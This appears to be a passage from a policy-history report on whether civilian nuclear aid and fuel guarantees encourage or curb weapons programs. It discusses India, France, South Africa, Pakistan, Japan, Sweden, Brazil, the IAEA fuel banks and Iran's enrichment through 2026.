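Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, while Miller counted power reactors. Many countries had agreements but no power reactors. Fuhrmann also found a link when he looked only at agreements about nuclear power, but Miller points out that twenty-four of the countries that signed them never started building a power reactor.

Five of those twenty-four (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also on Miller's list of states that pursued weapons without an energy program. Miller's study counts them as evidence that weapons programs don't need reactors, but a study of agreements would count them as evidence that civilian help is risky if the agreements came before the weapons programs. The overlap depends partly on the coding, because Australia, Egypt and Syria were not in the earlier version of Singh and Way's list of pursuers.

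An agreement that trains a few dozen engineers makes a weapons program cheaper, and the government loses little if the supplier cancels it. A country that gets a tenth of its electricity from imported fuel has gained the same skills but has much more to lose. On this account, governments should be most tempted to seek weapons after they have trained specialists but before they depend on power reactors. Only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began pursuing weapons, which fits this account. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that most weapons programs began before many countries had power reactors.

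Fuhrmann's finding may also arise partly because governments that already wanted weapons sought more agreements. The abstract of a Belfer Center talk on civilian nuclear agreements reports that states already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that states with a legal commitment not to build them were less likely to. A large power program takes longer and costs far more than signing an agreement, so it is probably a poorer sign that a government wants weapons.

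## Atomic energy agencies as lobbies for the bomb

In Sagan's domestic politics model, nuclear establishments push their governments toward weapons. Historians can test this claim with letters, minutes and budgets, which, unlike statistics, can sometimes show who inside a government first wanted a bomb.

An atomic agency can help a weapons program in three ways, but only the first makes the state want the bomb more. It can create demand by persuading leaders who had shown no interest. It can meet existing demand by supplying the plutonium and designs that leaders ask for. Or it can keep the option open by continuing research and resisting treaty limits while governments change or fail to decide.

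Historians try to tell these roles apart by process tracing, which means putting proposals, orders and spending in sequence and checking who acted at each step. Dates can rule out an explanation, because a cause has to come before its effect, but they are less useful for proving one. If a scientist sends a memo and the prime minister approves its proposal a month later, the memo may have changed the prime minister's mind, or the prime minister may have asked for it.

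### India's plutonium before China's test

The physicist Homi Bhabha ran India's nuclear program from 1948 until his death in 1966, with a great deal of foreign help. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022) describes how Britain supplied drawings and fuel for a research reactor that started up in 1956. That year Canada agreed to build the 40-megawatt CIRUS reactor as development aid, and the United States provided its heavy water. In 1959 Bhabha bought designs for a plutonium separation plant from an American company, Vitro International, a sale that caused no controversy at the time. Because Indian engineers built the plant, it came under no safeguards. It separated its first plutonium in May 1964.

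India had promised Canada that it would use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes. By mid-1964 it had replaced the Canadian uranium in the reactor with its own, and Bhabha held that this freed the fuel from Canadian controls. State Department analysts noticed that India was changing the core every six months, unusually often for such a reactor but suited to making weapon-grade plutonium. *Civil Nuclear Energy Programs and the Nonproliferation Paradox in South Asia* (Ahmed and Ashraf) puts the reactor's plutonium output at 9 to 13 kilograms a year, enough for three or four bombs.

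India bought the separation designs three years before its 1962 border war with China and five years before China's first nuclear test, in October 1964. So China's bomb can't explain why India learned to separate plutonium. The purchase doesn't prove that Bhabha wanted a weapon, because he planned a series of reactors that would run on plutonium.

Homi Bhabha's letters suggest that he wanted India to be able to build a bomb quickly. In 1960 he advised the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that India should produce plutonium but not turn it into bombs, according to archival documents in the Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves*. But he thought India should be able to match a Chinese test within a few months, and that regular Chinese production of weapons would call for a small Indian deterrent. In April 1964 a press report claimed that his commission was seeking a government decision to build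 the bomb. In *Note, Homi Bhabha to Shri Lal Bahadur Shastri* (1964), Bhabha called this false and said no such proposal had gone to Shastri or Nehru. Shastri, who became prime minister that June, already handled atomic energy matters and would have known of one.

### Bhabha's broadcast

Bhabha began to press for the bomb in public only after China's test. Eight days later he said on All-India Radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost less than about $21 million, and fifty two-megaton hydrogen bombs about $31 million, or roughly $620,000 each. He had elsewhere put the cost of one two-megaton explosion at $600,000, based on an American report about nuclear explosives for civil engineering, so he seems to have multiplied that price by fifty. That would leave out the cost of the reactors, the plutonium plant and the aircraft. In January 1965 he told Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science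 adviser, that making and testing one crude device would cost about $10 million.

The broadcast gave supporters of a bomb an argument. Most speakers at a Congress party meeting that November wanted a bomb, and members of parliament quoted Bhabha's figures against Shastri, who had said India was too poor to build one. Shastri still refused. India Environment Portal's *Shastri gets his way on nuclear policy* credits his success partly to two senior colleagues, Morarji Desai and Krishna Menon, who disliked each other but both supported him. But on November 27 he told parliament that Bhabha wanted to develop nuclear devices for peaceful purposes, and at about that time a small group at the Trombay research center began work on underground explosions. The CIA regarded this as a compromise that let opponents of a bomb say India's policy hadn't changed, while supporters didn't lose a year of work.

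The most explicit case for a weapon came from the foreign ministry, where K. R. Narayanan, director of the China division, argued in a November 1964 paper that India's only real answer to China was a bomb of its own. The Wilson Center writes that his approach "ultimately won the day" under Indira Gandhi, who became prime minister in 1966. *Waiting for the Bomb* (Joshi 2017) finds that senior officials rejected the paper and that Narayanan submitted it again in April 1970. For the 1960s, Joshi's account is more convincing, since Narayanan would have had little reason to resubmit a paper that had already become policy.

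India's armed forces don't seem to have pushed for a bomb. A defense ministry note of August 1965 called China's test a long-term threat and focused on conventional weapons. In Sagan's model, scientists usually find sponsors in the military, but Bhabha's main supporters were politicians.

### Reactors offered in place of a bomb

In the 1960s American officials tried to use civilian technology to reduce India's interest in the bomb, something the planners of Atoms for Peace had never tried with any government. In 1963 the United States agreed to sell India its first power reactors, at Tarapur, with a loan of up to $80 million and thirty years of fuel. Sarkar argues that the Kennedy administration made the sale because it feared that India would respond to a Chinese bomb by building its own. Two earlier historians of the program, George Perkovich and Itty Abraham, thought economic motives mattered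 more.

The intention to steer India away from a bomb is clearer from 1964 on. Days before China's nuclear test, a State Department committee considered a proposal for "dramatic projects" that would capture Indians' imagination. Wiesner later suggested satellites, desalination and help with peaceful nuclear explosions, the last of which arms control officials rejected. Officials hoped that reactors and rockets would give India the prestige it might otherwise seek from a bomb, and would use up money and engineers that could have gone into weapons.

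The attempt failed. India accepted the reactors but refused to sign the NPT, and it set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. Washington had also used pressure, so the case is not a clean test of whether civilian benefits can satisfy a government. President Lyndon Johnson's aides delayed the Tarapur fuel contract for about two months, hoping to soften India's position on the NPT, and Johnson released food aid one month at a time.

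The offer also did not address India's main concern. In June 1966 the Indian diplomat V. C. Trivedi told visiting American scientists that a government's wish for prestige was fairly easy to deal with but its need for security was "far more difficult". The next year, Gandhi sent envoys to four nuclear powers to ask about security guarantees, and Johnson made no commitment. The American attempt is therefore weak evidence of how reactors might affect a country that wants a bomb mainly for status.

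### From Sarabhai to the 1974 explosion

Bhabha died in a plane crash in January 1966. Ji (2021), in *Unfriendly guardians*, finds that the prime minister's office favored Vikram Sarabhai from the start as the next head of the atomic energy commission. Sarabhai was less attached to the explosives work than Bhabha had been. He accepted IAEA safeguards on a Canadian-designed power reactor, and newspapers and politicians attacked him for it. He neither encouraged nor closed down the explosives group at Trombay.

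In April 1970, Sarabhai's department wrote a top-secret memo against building a bomb. It argued that a few bombs wouldn't deter China and might drive Pakistan to build its own, and that an arsenal large enough to deter China would take resources India needed for economic growth. Raja Ramanna, a leading member of the explosives group, also signed the file. The department wrote the memo to prepare the prime minister for a parliamentary debate, so it may not record what each official privately wanted. The memo also addressed weapons and left room for a "peaceful" explosion, and in September 1971 Sarabhai told a conference in Vienna that his department was developing the engineering for one. Even so, an agency lobbying hard for an arsenal would hardly have given the prime minister such a thorough case against it.

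Gandhi was interested in nuclear weapons before Sarabhai died. In November 1970 a senior defense scientist told his staff to prepare a proposal for a long-range missile because "Mrs. Gandhi wanted it", and said the pieces should be in place for a nuclear explosion. India defeated Pakistan in December 1971, and Sarabhai died at the end of that month. Homi Sethna, an engineer who had led construction of the plutonium plant, succeeded him. Historians generally date Gandhi's approval of the test to the autumn of 1972, but Sarkar found no document recording it.

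On May 18, 1974, India exploded a plutonium device with a yield of 8 to 12 kilotons in the Rajasthan desert. India made the plutonium in the CIRUS reactor. *Nuclear Security 2012*, a volume on proliferation, says the plutonium came from Canadian fuel, but going by Sarkar's dates, it could have come from Indian uranium.

The Indian army began digging the test shaft in October 1973, and the scientists planned to set off the device in February. They had to wait until May because the engineers struck water and had to start again elsewhere. The American ambassador, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, thought Gandhi had staged the explosion to distract the country from a railway strike that month, but these dates make that unlikely.

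China's test explains why explosives work began in late 1964 better than it explains why India waited almost ten years to test. The scientists' enthusiasm doesn't explain the delay either, because they had worked on explosives for about eight years before a prime minister told them to go ahead. India's atomic energy agency clearly made a bomb feasible and kept the option open under three prime ministers. Bhabha's broadcast is the best evidence that the agency also created demand for a bomb, but he was responding to China, and Shastri turned him down. Still, without the foreign-designed reactor and separation plant, Gandhi would have had far less to approve in 1972.

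### France's agency and its governments

The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, did much more than India's agency to prepare for a bomb before the French government decided to build one. But foreign civilian aid contributed little to this work. Charles de Gaulle's government founded the CEA in October 1945, eight years before Eisenhower's speech. Some of its scientists had trained in the wartime atomic project in Montreal, but the American secrecy law of 1946 cut off most official help. France is evidence that an atomic agency can act as a lobby, but not that Atoms for Peace created such lobbies.

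The demand for a French bomb may have existed before the CEA did, depending partly on what de Gaulle wanted in 1945. The Nuclear Museum quotes the agency's mission, which named national defense alongside science and industry. *The creation of the atomic energy commisariat* treats the agency's founding as a sign that de Gaulle was determined to restore France's position by getting the bomb. Billaud, a physicist who joined the weapons work in 1954, also lists nuclear weapons among the agency's original purposes.

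De Gaulle left office in January 1946, however, and the first scientific head of France's atomic energy agency (CEA), Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist who opposed military work. The government removed him in 1950. Pierre Guillaumat, who took over the administration the next year, strongly favored a bomb. *Political Designs*, a history of French reactors, finds that the CEA's leaders had sole control of the nuclear program through the early 1950s and chose graphite reactors, which are good at making plutonium. A junior minister, Félix Gaillard, presented their five-year plan in 1952.

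In 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France began the process of deciding on nuclear weapons, according to an official timeline from the CEA (2025). The agency set up a weapons office under Colonel Albert Buchalet with a deliberately bland name, the Office of General Studies. Billaud remembers it having only five employees. The CEA signed agreements with the armed forces in 1955 and 1956. It therefore began preparing for a bomb before the formal decision, but ministers knew about the work and some were demanding a bomb themselves. In January 1956 the defense minister, General Pierre Billotte, wrote to the prime minister urging him to keep France's nuclear weapons independent of any European commitments, according to a summary of the letter by CVCE, a European history archive.

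The CEA did most to help a future bomb by protecting its own plutonium. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956* says that a planned European defense treaty would have limited France to 500 grams of plutonium a year, about a twentieth of what its first large reactor at Marcoule produced from 1956. Under an early plan for Euratom, the European atomic energy community, France would have needed its partners' consent to build a bomb. Guillaumat fought both plans. CVCE's *L’Euratom et les projets militaires de la France* adds that the agency's leaders feared having to share France's technical lead with other European countries. Parliament rejected the defense treaty in 1954 for many other reasons, so it is hard to say how much Guillaumat's opposition mattered.

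Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered a test in 1958. Reflets de la physique's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* dates his order to April, while *THE MAJOR DECISIONS THAT LED TO THE FRENCH NUCLEAR TESTS* puts the decision in principle at the beginning of the year. De Gaulle confirmed the decision after returning to power in June, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Vaïsse (1992), in *LE CHOIX ATOMIQUE DE LA FRANCE (1945-1958)*, attributes France's choice more to competition with its allies than to fear of an enemy. He finds that the decision became clearer after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced France and Britain to abandon a joint invasion of Egypt.

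The evidence best supports the view that the CEA, France's atomic energy agency, kept the option of a bomb open. Governments of the Fourth Republic lasted about six months on average, too short for any of them to build a plutonium industry, but Guillaumat ran the CEA for seven years. When Prime Minister Gaillard ordered a nuclear test, the agency had been preparing the bomb since 1954, and his own 1952 plan had helped to supply the plutonium.

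### South Africa's peaceful explosives

South Africa is probably the best case of a civilian agency starting a program before the country's leaders had asked for a weapon. Its Atomic Energy Board began in the late 1940s as a body to control the country's uranium, which it sold to the United States and Britain. After South Africa signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957, dozens of its scientists and engineers trained there, some at Argonne National Laboratory. An American company supplied the SAFARI-1 research reactor, which started up in 1965. The board's president, A. J. A. Roux, later credited much of his country's progress to American training.

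By about 1970, scientists at South Africa's Atomic Energy Board were studying nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. American scientists had made the idea respectable through Project Plowshare, a program that tested nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and India's explosives group used the same justification. South Africa's minister of mines approved preliminary research in 1971. Portugal still controlled Angola and Mozambique then, and no hostile army was near South Africa's borders. The country's security deteriorated most after the Portuguese revolution of April 1974 and the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975.

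In 1974 South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, approved the development of an explosive device and a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Former officials disagree about the device's purpose. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that South Africa had decided on a limited deterrent as early as 1974. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the successor to the Atomic Energy Board, wrote in 1995 that the purpose was peaceful until 1977, when the Soviet Union and the United States discovered the test site. After that P. W. Botha, who was defense minister and then prime minister, turned the program into a deterrent, and the state arms company, Armscor, took it over from the board.

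Both men had reasons to prefer their own versions. De Klerk could present the bomb as a response to the Soviet threat, and Stumpf could defend the record of a civilian agency. Documents might have settled the question, but officials destroyed most of the program's papers before de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built and dismantled its bombs. Historians therefore rely heavily on interviews, which can't establish what Vorster was thinking in 1974.

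Scientists at South Africa's Atomic Energy Board proposed an explosive device before the main security threat appeared, so the threat can't explain the original research, though it can explain why the research became a weapons program. This suggests that interest in a nuclear explosive began with the board, while most of the demand for a weapon came from political leaders. American aid contributed mainly through training. The American-supplied SAFARI-1 reactor stayed under safeguards, and the uranium in South Africa's bombs came from an enrichment plant the country built at home.

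### Agencies that did not lead

In Pakistan, a politician had to overrule the head of the atomic energy commission. The country set up the commission in 1956, and *Nuclear Security 2012* describes it as short of money and trained staff. The United States supplied a small research reactor and Canada supplied a 137-megawatt power reactor, both under safeguards. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, argued for a bomb from the mid-1960s. The military ruler, Ayub Khan, refused because of the cost and the risk to Pakistan's alliances.

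Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had wanted a nuclear weapon for years before Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission began to work on one. The commission's chairman, the physicist Ishrat Usmani, wanted nuclear power and was skeptical about weapons. In 1966 he publicly accused India of preparing a nuclear test. Bhutto came to power in December 1971, after India defeated Pakistan. A month later he called the country's scientists to a meeting in Multan, told them to build a bomb and replaced Usmani with Munir Ahmad Khan, who had been working at the IAEA.

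Pakistan's civilian program then helped make his demand feasible. Ahmed and Ashraf write that under Pakistan's 1972 plan, training from foreign projects would also have enabled the country to build parallel plants outside safeguards. This is a significant concession, since they argue elsewhere in the article that foreign suppliers treated Pakistan unfairly. It also supports the temptation argument, although Pakistan's government wanted a weapon before it planned to use civilian training to build one.

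In Japan, scientists tried to prevent military use from the beginning. In 1954 the Science Council of Japan demanded that nuclear research be open, democratic and independent. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 adopted those principles and limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes. The United States supplied Japan's first research reactor, and Britain supplied its first commercial power reactor. After China's nuclear test, interest in a bomb came from the top of the government. Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told President Johnson in January 1965 that if China had nuclear weapons, he personally felt Japan should have them too.

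Satō didn't start a weapons program. A cabinet intelligence office commissioned a secret study from outside scholars, who concluded by 1970 that Japan could make a bomb but would be more isolated and no safer if it did. A 1969 foreign ministry paper recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Diplomats therefore did more than the atomic energy commission to defend the option of building a bomb, though they depended on the civilian program's reactors and skills. Jacques Hymans argues that so many ministries, utilities and local governments have a say in Japanese nuclear policy that any leader would find it hard to turn the program toward weapons.

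In Sweden the armed forces were the first to want the bomb. The supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954, and the defense research institute studied how to build them. AB Atomenergi, a company owned jointly by the state and private firms, ran the civilian program and examined how its reactors could supply the plutonium. Prime Minister Tage Erlander's Social Democrats were divided over the bomb. From the late 1950s their government allowed research into protection against nuclear attack, which also preserved some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon. AB Atomenergi helped make the military's plan feasible, but Sweden's shift toward American fuel in the 1960s made a bomb harder to build.

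### Who chooses the advocates

Governments chose many of the people who later advised them about the bomb. France dismissed Joliot-Curie and appointed Guillaumat, and Bhutto replaced Usmani with Khan. A historian who starts with such an agency's memos could therefore credit the agency with a demand that came from the leader. India is a partial exception, because Sarabhai, whom Gandhi's office chose, restrained the explosives group for almost six years.

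Historians have studied these six countries because each considered a bomb, and this selection also makes nuclear agencies look more eager for weapons than they usually were. There is little sign that agencies in other countries with research reactors, such as Denmark, Greece or Portugal, campaigned for a weapon. Foreign training alone was evidently not enough to produce a lobby for the bomb.

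## Fuel supply guarantees and the states that insisted on enriching uranium

Fuel guarantees test a government's motives more directly than reactor exports do. If a government wants only electricity, assured foreign fuel should remove its main reason to build an enrichment plant. Iran had that assurance for its one power station and kept enriching, and Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have all wanted their own plants. But insisting on enrichment doesn't prove that a government wants a bomb, because it may distrust the supplier, resent being told what it can't do, or hope to sell fuel itself.

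### The cost of enriching for a few reactors

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A 1,000-megawatt light water reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching natural uranium to 4.5 percent for that fuel takes roughly 140,000 units. At an illustrative price of $150 a unit, enrichment costs about $21 million a year, or a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

Commercial enrichment plants serve dozens of reactors, so a country with one or two would pay far more per unit to enrich for itself. If it paid three times the market price, the extra $42 million a year would be a poor investment, but it would add only half a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, which a government worried about its fuel supply might accept as insurance. If a year without fuel would cost the country $470 million in lost electricity, its own plant would be worth the extra expense once the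 yearly chance of such a loss passed about 9 percent.

Storing fuel is a much cheaper way to insure against a supply interruption than building an enrichment plant. A year's supply of finished fuel might cost $70 million, and at 5 percent interest, holding it would cost about $3.5 million a year. A government that feared only an interruption should do this first. An enrichment plant wouldn't make a country independent unless the country also had its own uranium and could make fuel rods that fit its reactors.

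It takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work to produce 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. A plant sized for a single reactor, though far too small by commercial standards, could therefore make material for more than 25 bombs a year.

### The supply shocks of 1974 and 1978

In the early 1970s the United States enriched most of the uranium used by reactors outside the communist countries. In mid-1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because its plants had no spare capacity, and it made some existing foreign contracts conditional, including Brazil's. The halt came only weeks after India tested a nuclear device. It was a commercial failure more than a punishment, though the difference hardly mattered to customers planning reactors.

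Political decisions then disrupted supply. Canada, a major uranium exporter, suspended shipments to the European Community and Japan for most of 1977 while it negotiated stricter safeguards. In March 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. It covered existing customers too, so within a few years the United States stopped supplying Tarapur in India, although it had promised thirty years of fuel. The same law declared that the United States should be a reliable supplier and proposed an international fuel authority, which governments never created.

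Brazil ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse. In June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight more reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States objected to the transfer of that technology but couldn't stop the deal. After 1978 the United States withheld fuel for Angra 1 because Brazil refused safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, so Brazil turned to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

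The German enrichment process, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, never worked on a commercial scale. From 1979 Brazil ran a secret parallel program outside safeguards, in which the navy developed centrifuges. In 1987 President José Sarney announced that the country could enrich uranium. Brazil accepted full safeguards in the early 1990s through a joint inspection agency with Argentina, and it joined the NPT in 1998. In 2004 it still hid parts of its centrifuges from inspectors behind panels at its new Resende plant, which it said was to protect the design.

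The shocks strengthened Brazil's case for enrichment, but its interest began earlier. A Brazilian admiral, Álvaro Alberto, had arranged to buy German centrifuges in the early 1950s, when Brazil had no reactors and nobody had cut off supplies. Brazil's enrichment plant hasn't made it independent of foreign suppliers either. At the end of 2022 the state fuel company put the plant's output at about 70 percent of the needs of Angra 1, the smaller of the country's two power reactors. Spektor found that the navy wanted submarine propulsion, which explains Brazil's persistence better than the price or security of reactor fuel does.

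Other governments also reduced their reliance on the United States. France led the Eurodif enrichment consortium, Japan developed centrifuges, and Argentina started its secret plant at Pilcaniyeu in the year the American law passed. Most of these projects had begun or been under discussion before the United States changed its supply terms. Still, distrust was reasonable, since the largest supplier had changed its terms twice in four years, first because it lacked enrichment capacity and then as a matter of nonproliferation policy.

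### Fuel banks

After inspectors found undeclared enrichment work in Iran in 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei proposed putting all fuel-making under multinational control. George W. Bush proposed that supplier states guarantee fuel to countries that gave up making it, and Barack Obama called for an international fuel bank. Two fuel reserves eventually opened under IAEA arrangements.

Russia keeps the first fuel reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. Under a 2010 agreement with the IAEA, it set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about two full loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. A state without nuclear weapons can ask for some if its supply has failed for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial and its nuclear activities are under safeguards. The IAEA's director general decides whether the state qualifies, and Russia has promised to license the export.

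The IAEA owns the second reserve, at Oskemen in Kazakhstan. Its board approved this fuel bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A member state can buy from it at market prices if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can't find a replacement commercially or through another government. The state must have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, the agency's latest review must have found no diversion, and no safeguards issue can be pending before the board.

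No state has drawn on either reserve. A simple explanation is that states can buy the fuel they need on the market, though the reserves could instead be deterring suppliers from cutting customers off. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) argued before the Kazakh bank opened that such schemes had little commercial appeal because most countries could already buy all the fuel they wanted. Neither reserve would have helped much in 1974, when the problem was a worldwide shortage of contracts. The reserves also hold uranium rather than finished fuel, so a buyer would still need a company to turn it into rods for its particular reactor. The uranium in Kazakhstan has to cross Russia or China to reach a port.

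Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, still opposed the proposals. When the IAEA board voted on the Angarsk reserve in November 2009, 23 members supported it, eight opposed it and three abstained. The opponents were Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. A year later nobody voted against the Kazakh bank, but six members abstained.

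Developing countries objected mainly to the precedent. In 2004 Bush had asked suppliers to refuse enrichment technology to any state without a working plant, which would have limited enrichment to the states already doing it. Developing countries feared that a voluntary fuel bank would become a reason to deny them a right they believed they had under Article IV, which their own governments had fought to strengthen. They also doubted that access to the fuel would be free of politics, since other governments can raise a safeguards issue on the IAEA board.

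The fuel bank in Kazakhstan doesn't require customers to renounce enrichment, so the fear that fuel guarantees would erode states' rights under Article IV hasn't come true there. But this also means that no government had to choose between the bank and its own enrichment plant, so the bank is a poor test of whether guaranteed fuel would satisfy states that wanted to enrich. The release conditions also excluded Iran, the country the proposals were mostly about, because the IAEA board had unresolved safeguards questions about it.

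### Iran before the revolution

Iran had to choose several times between relying on foreign fuel and enriching its own uranium. It began as an American customer. Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program* lists what the United States supplied between 1957 and 1979, including the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms that can be used to separate plutonium. From 1988 to 1992, Iran secretly reprocessed fuel pellets it had irradiated in that reactor.

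In the mid-1970s the Shah planned 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power. He lent France $1 billion and took an indirect 10 percent share in Eurodif, which came with a right to part of its output. He also considered investing in an enrichment plant in the United States. Buying into a foreign plant made commercial sense for a reactor fleet of that size, and advocates of fuel guarantees later recommended something similar.

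Iran also wanted a reprocessing plant, and Cleary describes how American negotiators said they would view one more favorably if several countries owned it. Iran rejected the idea in October 1975. The American ambassador, Richard Helms, reported that Iranians resented it as a way to impose international control and thought it absurd in a region where neighbors cooperated so little. Henry Kissinger supported the concept in public but called it a "fraud" in private, pointing out that the host could throw the foreign partners out and that their governments might not protest for fear of damaging other interests.

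Iran was an American ally at that time and nobody had cut off its fuel, so a bad experience with suppliers can't explain the refusal. Pride and equal treatment clearly mattered, and the weapons option probably did too. After India's 1974 test, a Paris interviewer quoted the Shah as saying that Iran would have a bomb "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". But Iran's chief negotiator became more open to a multinational plant after Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on a tougher policy, took office in 1977. Cleary concludes more generally that governments are most likely to give up fuel-making when they think it endangers a vital relationship with Washington.

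### Iran's fuel and Iran's centrifuges

The 1979 revolution ended the relationship and the power program. The new government canceled most of the Shah's orders and stopped its payments to Eurodif. When Iran later wanted enriched uranium, France refused to supply it. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, and Iran kept its share in the company but received no fuel. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign promises are worthless, though they tend to leave out that Iran withdrew first.

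Iran bought centrifuge designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan in 1987. It was at war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons against it, and the Eurodif dispute was still going on. Fear of Iraq and distrust of foreign fuel suppliers are both consistent with the timing, but a need for electricity is not, because Iran had no power reactor to fuel.

Russia agreed in 1995 to finish Iran's reactor at Bushehr, and in 2005 to supply its fuel and take the used fuel back. Russia began deliveries in December 2007, after a dispute over payments, and the reactor joined the grid in 2011. Iran then had a long-term foreign fuel contract for its only nuclear power station, but it continued to enrich uranium at Natanz, although it had no license to make fuel for Bushehr and its centrifuges could produce only a fraction of what the reactor needed.

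In August 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran the most complete fuel guarantee it ever received. They proposed to assure its supply and keep a buffer stock in another country. In return, Iran would make a binding commitment to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and the parties would review that commitment after ten years. Iran rejected the offer within days and resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. That autumn Russia suggested a jointly owned enrichment plant on Russian soil, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad invited foreign partners to invest at Natanz instead. Iran was evidently willing to share a plant on its own territory but not to accept a foreign plant as a substitute.

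The October 2009 offer was smaller and was a more precise test of the claim of need. The Tehran Research Reactor was running out of fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent, which Iran couldn't yet make. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium to Russia for further enrichment, and France would turn it into fuel for the reactor. Iranian negotiators accepted this in principle, but politicians in Tehran attacked it, and the government then insisted on exchanging the uranium inside Iran. In February 2010, Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent itself.

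In May 2010 Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send the same 1,200 kilograms to Turkey, so its position was not a simple refusal. The United States rejected that deal, partly because Iran's stock had grown so much that Iran would still have kept enough uranium for a bomb after further enrichment. Eurodif had also given Iran some reason to worry about handing over its uranium first. If that worry was the only obstacle, an exchange in stages would have resolved it.

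The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iranian enrichment rather than continuing the effort to replace it. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to run about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. It also accepted intrusive inspections. The main inducement was relief from sanctions, and civilian nuclear help was a minor part of the package. Iran complied until the United States withdrew in 2018, and began exceeding the limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent, a level its power and research reactors don't use. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, judged that Iran was expanding its program largely to press Washington to return to the deal.

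### The consortium proposals and two wars

In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its Arab neighbors. The United States wanted enrichment inside Iran to end, while Iranian officials showed interest in a consortium if the plant was in Iran. In early June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly rejected the American proposal. As in 2005, the two sides disagreed over whether Iran would enrich uranium on its own soil.

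Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States joined the bombing nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors also couldn't find out what had happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran held before the strikes.

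A new war began on February 28, 2026. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement, and Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return, as The Straits Times' *Vance hails 'good foundation' for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026) reported. The agreement soon collapsed, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Large-scale fighting has mostly stopped, but the American blockade and the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz continue.

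The American position on enrichment has become less clear. In October Vance told Reuters that Iran should do "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity". DeCamp took this to mean that a reduction might be enough (*Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment*, 2026), while Al-Monitor noted that Vance might only have meant a first step (*US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts*, 2026). Iran's position is firmer. In November its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in an interview that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" (quoted in RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). A day later President Donald Trump said that the United States didn't need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

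Bushehr survived and, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), was the only place in Iran that inspectors visited in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November. Inspectors therefore still have access to the reactor, which runs on guaranteed foreign fuel, but not to the enrichment program that Iran refused to give up in exchange for such fuel.

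### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Unlike the states that insisted on enriching uranium, the United Arab Emirates banned enrichment and reprocessing by law in 2009 and made the same commitment in its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It then bought four South Korean reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity, and split its first fuel contracts among six companies. Supporters of fuel guarantees had hoped for this kind of arrangement, though the Emirates relied on the ordinary market for its fuel. It gave $10 million to the fuel bank but has never needed its fuel.

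The promise wasn't entirely voluntary, since Middle East Eye notes that the United States made its cooperation conditional on it. The Emirates also depended on American protection and had never shown much sign of wanting a bomb, so they may have had little desire for weapons that the reactors could reduce. The agreement also lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons a better deal.

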